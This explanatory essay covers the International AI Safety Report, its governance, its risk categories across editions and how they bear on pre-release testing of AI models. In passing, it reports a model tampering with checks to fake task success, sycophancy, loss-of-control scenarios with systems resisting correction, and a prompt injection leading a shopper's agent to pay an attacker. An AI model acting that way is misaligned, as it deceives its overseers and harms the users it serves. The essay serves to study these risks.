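# The International AI Safety Report's risk categories and their influence on what gets tested

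## What is the International AI Safety Report, and what is a testing agenda?

The International AI Safety Report is a series of scientific reviews of what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it may cause and how people can manage that harm. It grew out of the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, has chaired it from the start. The report reviews published research, without running its own tests, and sorts the risks into three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

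Government bodies and AI companies run tests, and each decides which risks to test for. Their choices overlap with the Report's list, but the overlap alone does not show who influenced whom, because some of the same organisations contributed to both.

In the Report's second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The definition covers chatbots, image generators, and AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, but it excludes spam filters. They also include AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, because scientists can adapt models of that kind to several problems.

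### Who writes the Report and who has the last word

The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a short statement by the chair of the Bletchley summit, sets out the mandate. The UK commissioned Bengio and promised to provide a secretariat. The countries at the summit agreed to support a review that would summarise existing research, identify priorities for new research and make no policy recommendations, though they expected it to inform policy at home and abroad.

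The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the working rules in February 2024. Bengio, as Chair, decides the scope, chooses the writers and settles the final wording. An Expert Advisory Panel of government nominees meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. The Chair and the secretariat seek consensus among the members. If there is none, the Chair decides, and members who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. Under these rules, a government can record an objection but cannot add a risk to the list or remove one.

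The UK government wrote the rules for the interim report and the first edition, and intended to revisit them before later ones. Its page for the interim report described the Panel as overseeing the work, but the rules gave the Panel less power than that. The division of power looks the same in the second edition, where Bengio and colleagues describe the Panel's contribution as "technical feedback only" and give the writing team full discretion over the content. In the foreword to the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) noted with approval that the UK, the report's sponsor, had agreed to the scientists' "complete independence".

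Counts of the Panel's membership vary because the phrase "over 30 countries and international organisations" combines two kinds of nominator. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the announcement on Bengio's website (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), lists 29 nations for the second edition, plus the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), for a total of 32 nominees. The first edition had 30 nations and the same three organisations. The country missing from the second edition is the United States, which did not back it. The United States still had a nominee in July 2025, and *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) still gave the number of countries as 30 that November.

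The nominees on the July 2025 membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* include Canada's chief science adviser, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a Sony executive for Japan and a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce. Besides commenting on drafts, members must share and promote the findings in their own countries. That gives the Report a direct route into government, especially in the UK and the US. The British nominee was chief scientific adviser in the department that runs the UK's AI testing body, and the American nominee came from the department that runs the US one.

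The secretariat is even closer to testing because some of its staff work at the UK AI Security Institute, which itself tests advanced models. The rest work at Mila, the AI research institute in Quebec where Bengio works. The second edition credits nine people at the UK institute and five at Mila. The UK government (2025) agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until they find a long-term international home for it. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat has no say over the final text, but it advises the Chair on whom to recruit as writers, collates the Panel's comments and coordinates the edits that follow.

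AI companies also review drafts. For the second edition, 18 businesses did so, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The first edition's industry reviewers included the Chinese developer Zhipu but not OpenAI. Civil society groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and RAND also comment, and the writers adopt the suggestions they think appropriate. Most of the writers come from universities and research institutes, but they also include Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. People who test AI for a living therefore had a chance to tell the writers which risks they considered important, and they knew the writers' views before the public did, though none of this shows that a company or an institute steered the text.

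### The editions so far

The series consists of three main reports and two shorter Key Updates.

| Publication | Date | Summit that followed or received it |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 |
| First edition | 29 January 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | – |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | – |
| Second edition | 3 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, India, February 2026 |

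The dates of the Key Updates come from the Australian government's republished versions, *First key update* (2025) and *Second key update* (2025). The second edition's release date comes from PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

The writers added the Key Updates because no single annual report could keep up with the field, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl argued in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The writers stopped work on the first edition on 5 December 2024, but before it came out OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were strong enough for Bengio to add a separate note about them at the front. The second edition covers research published before December 2025, so its evidence is now a year old.

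In July 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released a preliminary report, which is separate from the International AI Safety Report. The two are easy to confuse because Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). The next AI summit will take place in Geneva in June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). Each main edition of the International AI Safety Report so far has appeared in time for a summit, so a third edition before Geneva would fit the pattern.

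### The evidence dilemma and the case for testing

The International AI Safety Report aims to help governments with what it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their effects accumulates slowly. Governments that act early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the second edition to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, because the dilemma is worst where scientific evidence is most limited.

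Testing a model before release is one way to ease the dilemma, because it produces some evidence before anyone gets hurt. In 2025 several companies tested whether their new models could help a novice develop biological weapons. They could not rule it out, so they released the models with extra safeguards. But test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in real use, a problem the International AI Safety Report calls the "evaluation gap".

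Categories such as malicious use are too broad to test directly, so testers work by risk domain. A risk domain is a named area of possible harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, that is specific enough to plan a test for. An institute's or company's testing agenda is the set of domains it decides to test and the priority it gives each.

Within a domain, a capability evaluation measures what a model can do. A tester might give an AI agent real software containing known security flaws and count how many it finds. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues cite, an agent found 77% of the flaws. A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. A tester might set a programming task that the model can either solve honestly or appear to solve by tampering with the checks, and count how often it tampers. The two evaluations can give different results,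 since a model may be able to cheat but seldom do it.

Red-teaming is a looser exercise in which people or automated systems act as attackers and look for weaknesses. Companies do it in-house and also invite outsiders, who usually get less access but may notice different things.

AI developers and national institutes set most of the testing agendas that matter for the Report's influence. Developers publish frontier AI safety frameworks, which name the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025, and the frameworks differ in the risks they cover and in the results that trigger action. National institutes are public bodies that test advanced AI, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The UK institute was the first, and both it and the Report began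 at the Bletchley summit, with the same governments discussing the same worries. On 2 November 2023, the day of the Report's mandate, governments there also agreed to collaborate on testing and work towards shared methods, and the UK launched what was then called the AI Safety Institute, according to the UK government's *Safety testing chair's statement of session outcomes* (2023). Testers had no text of the Report to follow until the interim report came out six months later, in May 2024.

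### Why someone has to choose

Nobody can test for everything. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons requires biologists who can write realistic questions and judge the answers. Testing its hacking ability requires a practice network for it to attack, and testers have to repeat each run because results vary, which takes computing power and time. Bengio and colleagues point out that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival.

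Suppose an institute receives a model three weeks before release. It has four teams, and each needs the full three weeks to test one domain. If its staff think of ten domains worth testing, six will go untested, however good the teams are.

Testers also need access to the model. Linford (2026) reports in *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen* that in October 2026 the US government dropped a request that American companies withhold new models from the UK institute. An institute with the right domains on its agenda and the right experts on its staff may still be unable to test a model that its developer withholds.

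A list of risks could influence what gets tested because budgets and specialists are scarce. Bengio and colleagues describe risk management as a cycle in which people identify risks, analyse and evaluate them, reduce them, and govern the whole process. Lists of risk categories can serve as a starting point for the identification stage. If a risk is missing at that stage, people may never design a test for it. Open-ended red-teaming, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and reports of real incidents can still reveal unlisted problems, but planned tests with budgets and specialists usually start from a domain that somebody has already named.

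### Endorsing, borrowing and testing

Governments and companies can take up the Report to very different degrees, and the differences are easiest to see in invented cases.

Endorsing the Report means welcoming it. For example, ministers from forty countries could sign a summit declaration with a sentence thanking Bengio and the writers, while every institute in those countries carried on as before.

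Borrowing means using the Report's categories in one's own text. For example, a ministry might issue guidance on AI under the headings malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Officials may then think about AI in those categories, but the guidance doesn't require anyone to test anything.

Testing, as a degree of uptake, means running tests because of the Report. For example, the director of an institute that has only tested for cyberattacks and biological weapons might read the Report's pages on AI companions and hire two psychologists to measure whether a chatbot discourages lonely users from seeing their friends. The project plan would give the Report as the reason.

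This last degree is much harder to establish than the other two because it is a causal claim. Anyone can read a declaration or a set of headings, but to show that the Report caused a test, we need to know that the test began after publication and that the institute would not have run it anyway. If the director had hired the psychologists a year earlier, the same tests would not be evidence of the Report's influence. They might even be evidence of influence in the other direction, since the Report summarises the research that testers publish.

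## How does the Report sort risks, and how has the sorting changed?

The Report sorts risks by how harm comes about. In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues define malicious use as using AI to cause harm on purpose. Malfunctions occur when a system fails to work as its developer or user intended, and they can cause harm that nobody wanted. Systemic risks result from the wide deployment of general-purpose AI across society and the economy, and can arise even if every user is honest and every system works. For example, a translator may lose income when her clients switch to a chatbot that translates well.

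A single event can meet all three definitions, because one concerns a person's intent, another a system's failure and the third wide deployment across a society. Bengio and colleagues call the categories "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive" and offer them as a structured way to analyse how harm happens. They add that including a risk does not mean it is likely or severe, or that governments should act on it.

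Sorting risks by mechanism is useful because the mechanism often suggests the remedy. A company can ban a fraudster's account, and better training may reduce a model's errors, but neither helps the translator. Bengio and colleagues note that layers of safeguards mainly address accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and may do less about systemic risks.

### The headings in the second edition

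The Report divides malicious use into four headings. "AI-generated content and criminal activity" covers fraud, extortion, defamation, bullying and sexual images made without the subject's consent. Scammers, for example, clone the voice of an executive or a relative and ask for money. In one study Bengio and colleagues cite, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. In a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said someone had made fake intimate images of them.

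"Influence and manipulation" covers attempts to change what people believe or do without their full awareness. In one experiment, people's beliefs about the answers to trivia questions moved by 17 percentage points after they talked to an AI system and by 9 points after they talked to other people. The Report lists criminal content under a separate heading, but many scams work by manipulating the victim, so fraud comes up under both.

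The category "Cyberattacks" includes using AI to find software flaws and write malicious code. Underground markets already sell ready-made AI tools to attackers with little skill. "Biological and chemical risks" covers AI help with making weapons, such as details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions.

The malfunctions category has only two headings. One of them, "Reliability challenges", covers invented facts (hallucinations), basic reasoning errors, failures on unfamiliar inputs, mistakes in tool use, and breakdowns between AI agents working together. One system cited a nonexistent reduced fare for bereaved passengers. In a medical study, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of questions.

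The other malfunction is "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. According to Bengio and colleagues, this requires a system that can undermine human control, tends to use that ability, and is deployed where it has the opportunity. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others think AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

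Systemic risks also have two headings. "Labour market impacts" covers jobs and wages. By one estimate, AI could do or help with tasks in about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. When the Report was finished, studies in the United States and Denmark had found no effect on overall employment, though other studies had found falling employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

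"Risks to human autonomy" concerns people's ability to form their own beliefs and act on them. It covers fading skills, emotional dependence on chatbots, and automation bias, which is the habit of trusting a machine's output without checking it. One study found that clinicians' ability to find tumours without AI had fallen by 6% three months after they started using it for that task.

### Boundary cases

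Manipulation is the hardest risk to categorise. The International AI Safety Report puts it under malicious use, which fits propagandists and fraudsters, but the same pages also describe unintended manipulation. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, which may reward a model for telling users what they want to hear. Researchers call this sycophancy, and it is closer to a malfunction. Companies that optimise companion apps for engagement want to keep customers coming back, not to hurt them, but several studies have found that such apps can foster psychological dependence. If manipulative content spreads widely enough, it could also erode public trust in information, which the Report describes as a systemic effect.

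Bengio and colleagues cite one experiment in two categories. In it, 1,506 people wrote about social media with an AI system whose suggestions leaned towards one opinion. Their own beliefs moved by 13 percentage points, and fewer than 30% of them noticed the slant. The experiment appears under malicious use, as a measure of AI's power to manipulate, and under systemic risks, in the discussion of automation bias. Both uses are reasonable, because outside a laboratory a propagandist might choose the slant, or it might come from the training data without anyone having chosen it. Measuring how far people's beliefs move doesn't show which category the harm belongs to.

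Loss of control shares a category with the imaginary fare for bereaved passengers, despite their different stakes. The argument for grouping them is that the same kind of flaw in training can produce both trivial and serious failures. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned the wrong goal, though no harm followed. In a loss-of-control scenario, a far more capable system would pursue a goal that nobody meant to give it and would resist correction.

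The case for separating ordinary errors from loss of control is that ordinary errors come from too little competence, while loss of control requires a great deal. Bengio and colleagues noted that the AI agents of 2025 failed at long tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to obstacles. They counted these weaknesses among the reasons such agents could not yet cause a loss of control. Making agents more reliable may therefore remove a barrier to losing control of them, so asking whether "malfunctions" as a whole are getting better or worse would make little sense.

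Loss of control can also fall outside malfunctions. Someone could instruct an AI system to escape human control, either out of malice or because they believe AI should be free. The malicious case fits the definition of malicious use, but the other is harder to place because the person may not intend any harm. People could also lose control more slowly, by handing over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer direct events themselves. The Report calls this passive loss of control and discusses similar scenarios under human autonomy, a systemic risk.

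Fraud can fall under both malicious use and malfunctions. Suppose a thief tells an AI agent to send a fake invoice to one company, but the agent misreads the instruction and sends it to four hundred pensioners. The fraud is malicious use, and sending the invoice to the pensioners is also a malfunction because the agent did not do what the thief intended.

An AI system can also be the target of an attack. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or database for someone else's AI agent to read. Suppose a shopper's agent reads such a page and pays the attacker. The attacker intended the harm, but the agent also failed the shopper. Bengio and colleagues describe these attacks in a box in their section on reliability, and refer readers to the section on cyberattacks for more about AI systems as targets. The Report does not provide a rule for choosing a category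 if an official has to record the incident under only one.

Other harms have no heading of their own. For example, governments could use AI to analyse large streams of data for surveillance and social control. Bengio and colleagues mention this only in their chapter on risk management, as a possible side effect of tools that strengthen public administration. Whether it counts as malicious use depends on who is judging the intent, since a government that watched its citizens this way would probably say it intended to keep order.

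### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The Report and the EU's AI Act use "systemic risk" in almost opposite ways. In the glossary to the second edition, Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks as those that arise from changes in human behaviour, organisations or society "rather than directly from AI capabilities". They quote the Act's definition of a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" and has a significant impact.

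The Report classifies the risk that a model could help someone build a biological weapon as malicious use, but it can be a systemic risk under the EU's definition because the harm would be large and would come from what the model can do. A slow decline in clerical jobs is a systemic risk in the Report, but it would meet the EU's definition only if somebody could tie it to the high-impact capabilities of particular models, which is much harder when hundreds of ordinary products contribute to it. An official using the Report's definition and another using the EU's could therefore both promise to test for systemic risks and run entirely different tests.

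The second edition is not fully consistent either. A footnote in its introduction defines systemic risks as the result of widespread deployment, while the glossary also includes AI development as a cause. If competition led companies to cut corners on safety before deploying a model, the resulting risk could fit only the glossary's definition.

### Where the three categories came from

The first edition, the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), sorted risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and the two later editions kept all three categories. None of the editions credits anyone for the categories where it introduces them, so their origin must be partly inferred.

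The closest precursor is a 2019 article by the AI governance researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe. They observed that people usually divided AI risks into misuse and accidents, and argued that this left out structural causes. These categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, such as the person who abused the technology or the system that misbehaved, while the deeper cause may be something earlier, such as competition. One of their examples was the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. It looked like a technical accident, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake while under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

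Misuse, accidents and structure closely match malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, although structure is broader. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used it to cover both how AI changes society and how social pressures make AI more dangerous. The Report's systemic risks mostly cover the effects of AI on society, and the interim report dealt with competitive pressure separately. The link to the article is only a resemblance. Dafoe is listed as an informal reviewer of the second edition, but the three categories had been in print for over a year before anyone could review that edition.

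A nearer candidate is *Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI*, a discussion paper that the UK government published in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. It grouped risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control, and discussed "cross-cutting risk factors". The interim report had a part with that name. Both also used the heading "dual use science", which means research that people can use for good or harm.

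The interim report sorted two risks differently from the discussion paper, which counted bias as a societal harm and gave loss of control its own group. In the interim report, Bengio put both under malfunctions, next to faulty products. The same government department published both documents, and their shared headings make it plausible that the interim report borrowed from the discussion paper, but nothing in its presentation of the categories confirms this.

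The summit's opening discussions covered a third set of themes: misuse, unpredictable advances in AI, loss of control, and the integration of AI into society. Misuse and loss of control correspond to parts of the Report, and integration into society resembles systemic risk. Unpredictable advances fit none of the three categories, because they are a reason harm might surprise people rather than a kind of harm.

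Only the links to the summit are documented. Governments at the summit commissioned the Report, and Bengio and colleagues cite the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued there, to explain the second edition's focus. This supports the idea of a common source, since the UK's testing institute also began at the summit and could have inherited the same interest in misuse and loss of control.

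### What changed between the editions

The interim report and the first edition each had 13 headings under the three categories, while the second edition has eight. The table also includes two topics discussed outside the categories.

| Category | Interim report (May 2024) | First edition (January 2025) | Second edition (February 2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content | Harm to individuals through fake content | AI-generated content and criminal activity | Kept, renamed |
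| Malicious use | Disinformation and manipulation of public opinion | Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation | Kept, broadened |
| Malicious use | Cyber offence | Cyber offence | Cyberattacks | Kept |
| Malicious use | Dual use science | Biological and chemical attacks | Biological and chemical risks | Kept, renamed |
| Malfunctions | Product functionality issues | Reliability issues | Reliability challenges | Kept |
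| Malfunctions | Bias and underrepresentation | Bias | – | Dropped in 2026 |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Loss of control | Loss of control | Kept |
| Systemic risks | Labour market | Labour market | Labour market impacts | Kept |
| Systemic risks | Global AI divide | Global AI research and development divide | – | Dropped as a heading in 2026 |
| Systemic risks | Market concentration and single points of failure | Market concentration and single points of failure | – | Single points of failure moved in 2026 |
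| Systemic risks | Environment | Environment | – | Dropped in 2026 |
| Systemic risks | Privacy | Privacy | – | Dropped in 2026 |
| Systemic risks | Copyright | Copyright | – | Dropped in 2026 |
| Systemic risks | – | – | Human autonomy | Added in 2026 |
| Outside the three | Cross-cutting risk factors | General challenges for risk management | Technical and institutional challenges | Moved out of the risks chapter in 2025 |
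| Outside the three | – | Open-weight models, in the risks chapter | Open-weight models, in the risk management chapter | Added in 2025, moved in 2026 |

The second edition kept all four headings under malicious use but dropped five of the six under systemic risks. Going by the contents pages, malicious use fills about 26 pages in both editions, while malfunctions shrank from about 22 pages to 13 and systemic risks from 39 to 12. Malicious use's share of the pages on the three categories therefore rose from under a third to about half. These figures are rough because the two editions have different layouts, but the change is too large for layout to explain.

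The new name for manipulation reflects a change in research. Earlier work focused on misleading content broadcast to the public, such as political disinformation. Bengio and colleagues report that attention has since moved to subtler effects, including sycophancy and emotional exploitation. The broader heading covers these too but remains under malicious use, where it fits less well than before.

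In the interim report, Bengio used "cross-cutting risk factors" to mean features of AI, or of the society around it, that make several harms more likely or more severe. The technical factors included developers' poor understanding of how their models work and the arrival of AI agents that need less oversight. The societal factors included slow regulation and the pressure on companies to release products quickly. A company that rushes a release may leave its model both easier for criminals to abuse and more prone to error, so the pressure does not belong to either category.

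The second edition includes much the same list in its chapter on risk management, as reasons why the risks are hard to manage. That chapter also now has a section on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The first edition discussed them at the end of its chapter on risks.

### Where the missing headings went

The second edition still lists single points of failure among the institutional challenges. If hospitals, banks and schools all rely on the same few models, one flaw can cause failures in all of them at once. Bengio and colleagues add that even models from different developers may share weaknesses, because they seem to process information in similar ways.

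Market concentration, the other half of the old heading, has no section. The Report discusses market failures, but uses the term to mean that companies do not bear the full cost of the harm they cause and that competition discourages caution. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, lists concentration of power among the challenges the edition reviews, but no heading covers it.

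The first edition listed the global research divide as a separate risk, because most of the world could come to depend on a few Western countries and China for AI. The second edition covers it under several other topics. The section on labour markets cites a study estimating that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones. The divide also comes up in an argument for open-weight models, which give poorer regions a way to take part in developing AI. A chart illustrating the reliance on a small number of models shows that 64.5% of notable models in 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China.

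The other four topics also still appear briefly. Privacy is now in a list of reliability failures, which includes an AI agent that exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool. Copyright appears as a possible reason for companies not to disclose their training data. The Report gives biased medical information as an example of a hallucination.

The first edition counted AI's growing use of energy, water and raw materials as a harm. In the second, Bengio and colleagues treat energy mainly as a possible limit on progress. They report that the largest training runs of 2030 may need 4 to 16 gigawatts, but conclude that energy shortages will probably not hold developers back before the end of the decade.

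Each heading in the second edition's chapter on risks covers recent findings, gaps in the evidence, possible remedies and challenges for policymakers. A topic that moves from its own heading to a paragraph elsewhere loses this coverage. Someone looking for a new test to design would find a list of open questions about AI companions, but no such list about biased hiring.

Some of the old headings never fit their topics well. The first edition put privacy under systemic risks, but its examples were models that leak personal data by accident and criminals who use AI to infer sensitive facts about people. By the Report's own definitions, the first is a malfunction and the second is malicious use. Copyright was also listed as a systemic risk, though copyright disputes often concern data that developers collect before they deploy anything. The systemic category had come to include whatever did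 not fit elsewhere, and the 2026 edition removed most of these topics from it.

### Why the writers narrowed the second edition

Besides the evidence dilemma, Bengio and colleagues give two reasons for limiting the second edition to emerging risks. One is that a narrower scope lets the Report complement other work, including that of the UN's scientific panel on AI. The other is that the Bletchley Declaration had already distinguished the particular safety risks at the frontier of AI, such as misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity, from broader concerns such as human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. Bengio writes in his foreword that the change followed "extensive consultation" but does not say whether governments, companies or the scientists themselves asked for it.

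The Report had already limited its scope in 2024, when the interim report left out AI that performs a single task, although such systems can also cause biased hiring decisions and car crashes. The writers had little time, so they focused on the technology that was advancing fastest and that researchers understood least. The interim report also left out autonomous weapons, because other forums covered them. These limits concerned the type of AI, and the 2026 Report added a limit on the type of risk.

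There are good reasons to narrow the Report's scope. A team that must review a fast-moving field every year can go deeper if it covers fewer subjects. A scientific review can do less to settle copyright, which is largely a legal question: the rules differ between countries, and cases are still before the courts. If another body assesses the broader effects of AI, readers lose little, and the two reviews need not compete.

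But the stated criterion does not explain which headings stayed. In the first edition, Bengio listed the harms from general-purpose AI that were already well established: scams, sexual images made without consent or showing children, biased outputs, unreliable outputs and violations of privacy. If the aim was to concentrate on uncertain risks, all five were candidates for removal, but only bias and privacy were removed.

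A focus on frontier AI capabilities does not explain the choice of headings either. An AI companion can make a lonely person dependent without being the most capable model on the market, yet the Report added a heading that covers companions. The criterion fits systemic risks especially poorly, since the glossary defines them as risks that do not come directly from capabilities. The Bletchley Declaration explains the headings better, because its list of broader concerns includes fairness and privacy, but it does not explain all of them. The choice looks like a series of judgements about where the Report could be most useful, which is legitimate but harder for outsiders to check than a rule.

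Critics can also point to the people whom the missing risks affect. Bias in the models people use now can lead to an unfair share of resources for some groups and the neglect of others. Handing such subjects to the UN panel left a gap at first, because the panel's preliminary report came out five months after the second edition. In the first edition, Bengio reported that the evidence of bias had grown since the interim report, that researchers had found subtler forms of it, and that no combination of techniques could fully resolve it. But a reader who sees only the 2026 list might assume that bias had become less of a problem.

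## Which of the three kinds of risk can be tested on a model before release?

Malicious use is the easiest of the Report's three categories to test before release, because much of it depends on whether a model can do a particular harmful task. Malfunctions are harder to test because, although testers can count a model's errors, they struggle to measure whether it would resist human control. Systemic risks mostly can't be tested before release, since they depend on what millions of people and their employers do once they have the model.

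For each of the second edition's eight headings, the table shows what testers can measure on a single model and what they still would not know.

| Heading | What testers can measure before release | What they still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content and criminal activity | Whether the model refuses to write a scam message or fake an intimate image | How many people will try, and how many victims they will reach |
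| Influence and manipulation | How far a conversation moves volunteers' beliefs | Whether the effect lasts or spreads through a population |
| Cyberattacks | Which security flaws the model finds and how far it gets into a practice network | How real defenders would respond |
| Biological and chemical risks | Answers to expert questions, and help to novices with harmless tasks | Whether anyone could make a working weapon |
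| Reliability challenges | Error rates on set questions and tasks | Who will rely on the answers, and whether anyone will check them |
| Loss of control | Relevant abilities, and behaviour in staged situations | Behaviour when the stakes are real, and how much access users will grant |
| Labour market impacts | Which work tasks the model can do | Hiring, wages and demand |
| Risks to human autonomy | Flattery and agreement with false beliefs in short conversations | Fading skills and dependence over months |

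### From a threat to a test

National institutes and AI developers run most of these tests. Cyberattacks show most clearly how a risk category leads to a test. Testers start with a threat model, which describes who might attack whom and what stops them today. For example, a small gang might want to lock a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. The gang can buy stolen passwords, but none of its members can navigate an unfamiliar network. If AI could do that for them, the gang could attack hospitals that it now leaves alone. The tester therefore measures how well the model navigates unfamiliar networks, and has little reason to check whether it can write a ransom note.

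The tester then turns the skill into tasks. The tester builds a practice network of 20 machines with known weaknesses, hides a file on the innermost one, and gives the model the software that such a gang would have. The tester can score the attempt as all or nothing, or give credit for each stage the model completes. Partial credit shows a model getting closer to finishing the task before it first succeeds.

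Results vary from run to run, so the number of runs matters. A model that succeeds 26% of the time would still fail ten runs in a row about one time in twenty, so ten failures are weak evidence of safety. After a hundred failures in a row, the success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3%. Even that may be too high, since a gang can keep trying and only needs to succeed once.

Before seeing any results, the tester and the developer should agree on a threshold and a response. They might decide that if the model reaches the file in two runs out of 20, the developer will offer it only to vetted security firms until outside red-teamers have failed to break its safeguards. People in the field call this an if-then commitment. Setting the threshold in advance makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient score, but choosing two runs is still a judgement about how much risk to accept.

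The score can overstate or understate the risk. A practice network may have no defenders, which makes an attack easier than it would be at a hospital, where staff might notice an intruder and disconnect the machine. But a tester with poor tools or little computing power may miss an ability that a determined attacker would find. Evidence from after release can at least check the threat model. Bengio and colleagues note that AI companies' own security analyses indicate that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyber operations. This shows that attackers are interested in AI, but not whether their attacks would have failed without it.

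### How much does a model help a novice?

Much of the worry about biological weapons concerns novices, because experts need less help. A model could enable more people to make a weapon if it replaced the training and experienced colleagues that novices lack. In the cheapest tests, evaluators ask the model written questions about laboratory problems and compare its answers with those of experts. These tests measure the model's knowledge, but not whether a novice could use it. A novice may not know what to ask, may misunderstand a correct answer, or may lack the manual skill for laboratory work.

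An uplift study directly measures how much a model helps people with a task. Researchers recruit people without laboratory training and randomly assign them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the model. Everyone attempts the same task, and graders who do not know who had the model mark the results. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results.

Suppose 10 of 40 people succeed with the internet alone, and 14 of 40 succeed with both the internet and the model. The uplift is 10 percentage points, but with groups this small the 95% confidence interval runs from about minus 10 to plus 30. The model may have made no difference or more than doubled the success rate. To have a good chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points, researchers would need over 300 people in each group, all supervised in a laboratory. Researchers who run small studies therefore often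 conclude that they cannot rule out uplift, and several companies reached the same conclusion in 2025.

Nobody can ethically ask the volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, so they work with harmless microbes or write plans that experts grade. Someone then has to judge how far success at the substitute task predicts success at making a weapon. Experts can disagree about that, and neither side can run the experiment that would settle it.

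Researchers who published their tasks and full results would show attackers where a model is most useful. But if they publish only a summary, outsiders cannot check the marking or repeat the study. A minister who reads that a model gave "limited uplift" then has to trust whoever wrote it, which may be the company selling the model.

### Putting a number on reliability

Reliability tests carry little danger, so testers can publish their methods and anyone can check the calculations. But the results depend heavily on how testers define reliability. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 questions that require a written answer, on subjects that include law, health and software. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues,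 2025) argues that many other tests encourage models to guess, since a model loses nothing by guessing if a wrong answer and a blank both score zero. The test's main score penalises wrong answers but not refusals.

The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as follows:

hallucination rate = incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

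The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, so the formula leaves out correct answers.

In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 11%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Out of 3,000 questions, it failed 1,260. It gave wrong answers to about 139 of those (11%), which is less than 5% of the whole test, and gave a partial answer or none to the rest.

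Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50%, but roughly one in five of its full answers was wrong. The company's net score for the model, the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, was 48. Together, the two figures imply that it answered about 65% of the questions correctly and 17% incorrectly. In the table, the first two columns of figures are the company's, except for Opus 5.5's share of correct answers, and the last column is calculated from them.

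| Model and effort setting | Month (2026) | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | October | 48% | 4% | about 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | October | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | October | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | October | – | 50% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum | November | – | 55% | – |
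| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | November | – | 59% | – |

Opus 5.5 gave more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also more than three times as many wrong ones. A researcher who checks every answer might prefer Opus, but Carbon would be safer for someone who doesn't check any.

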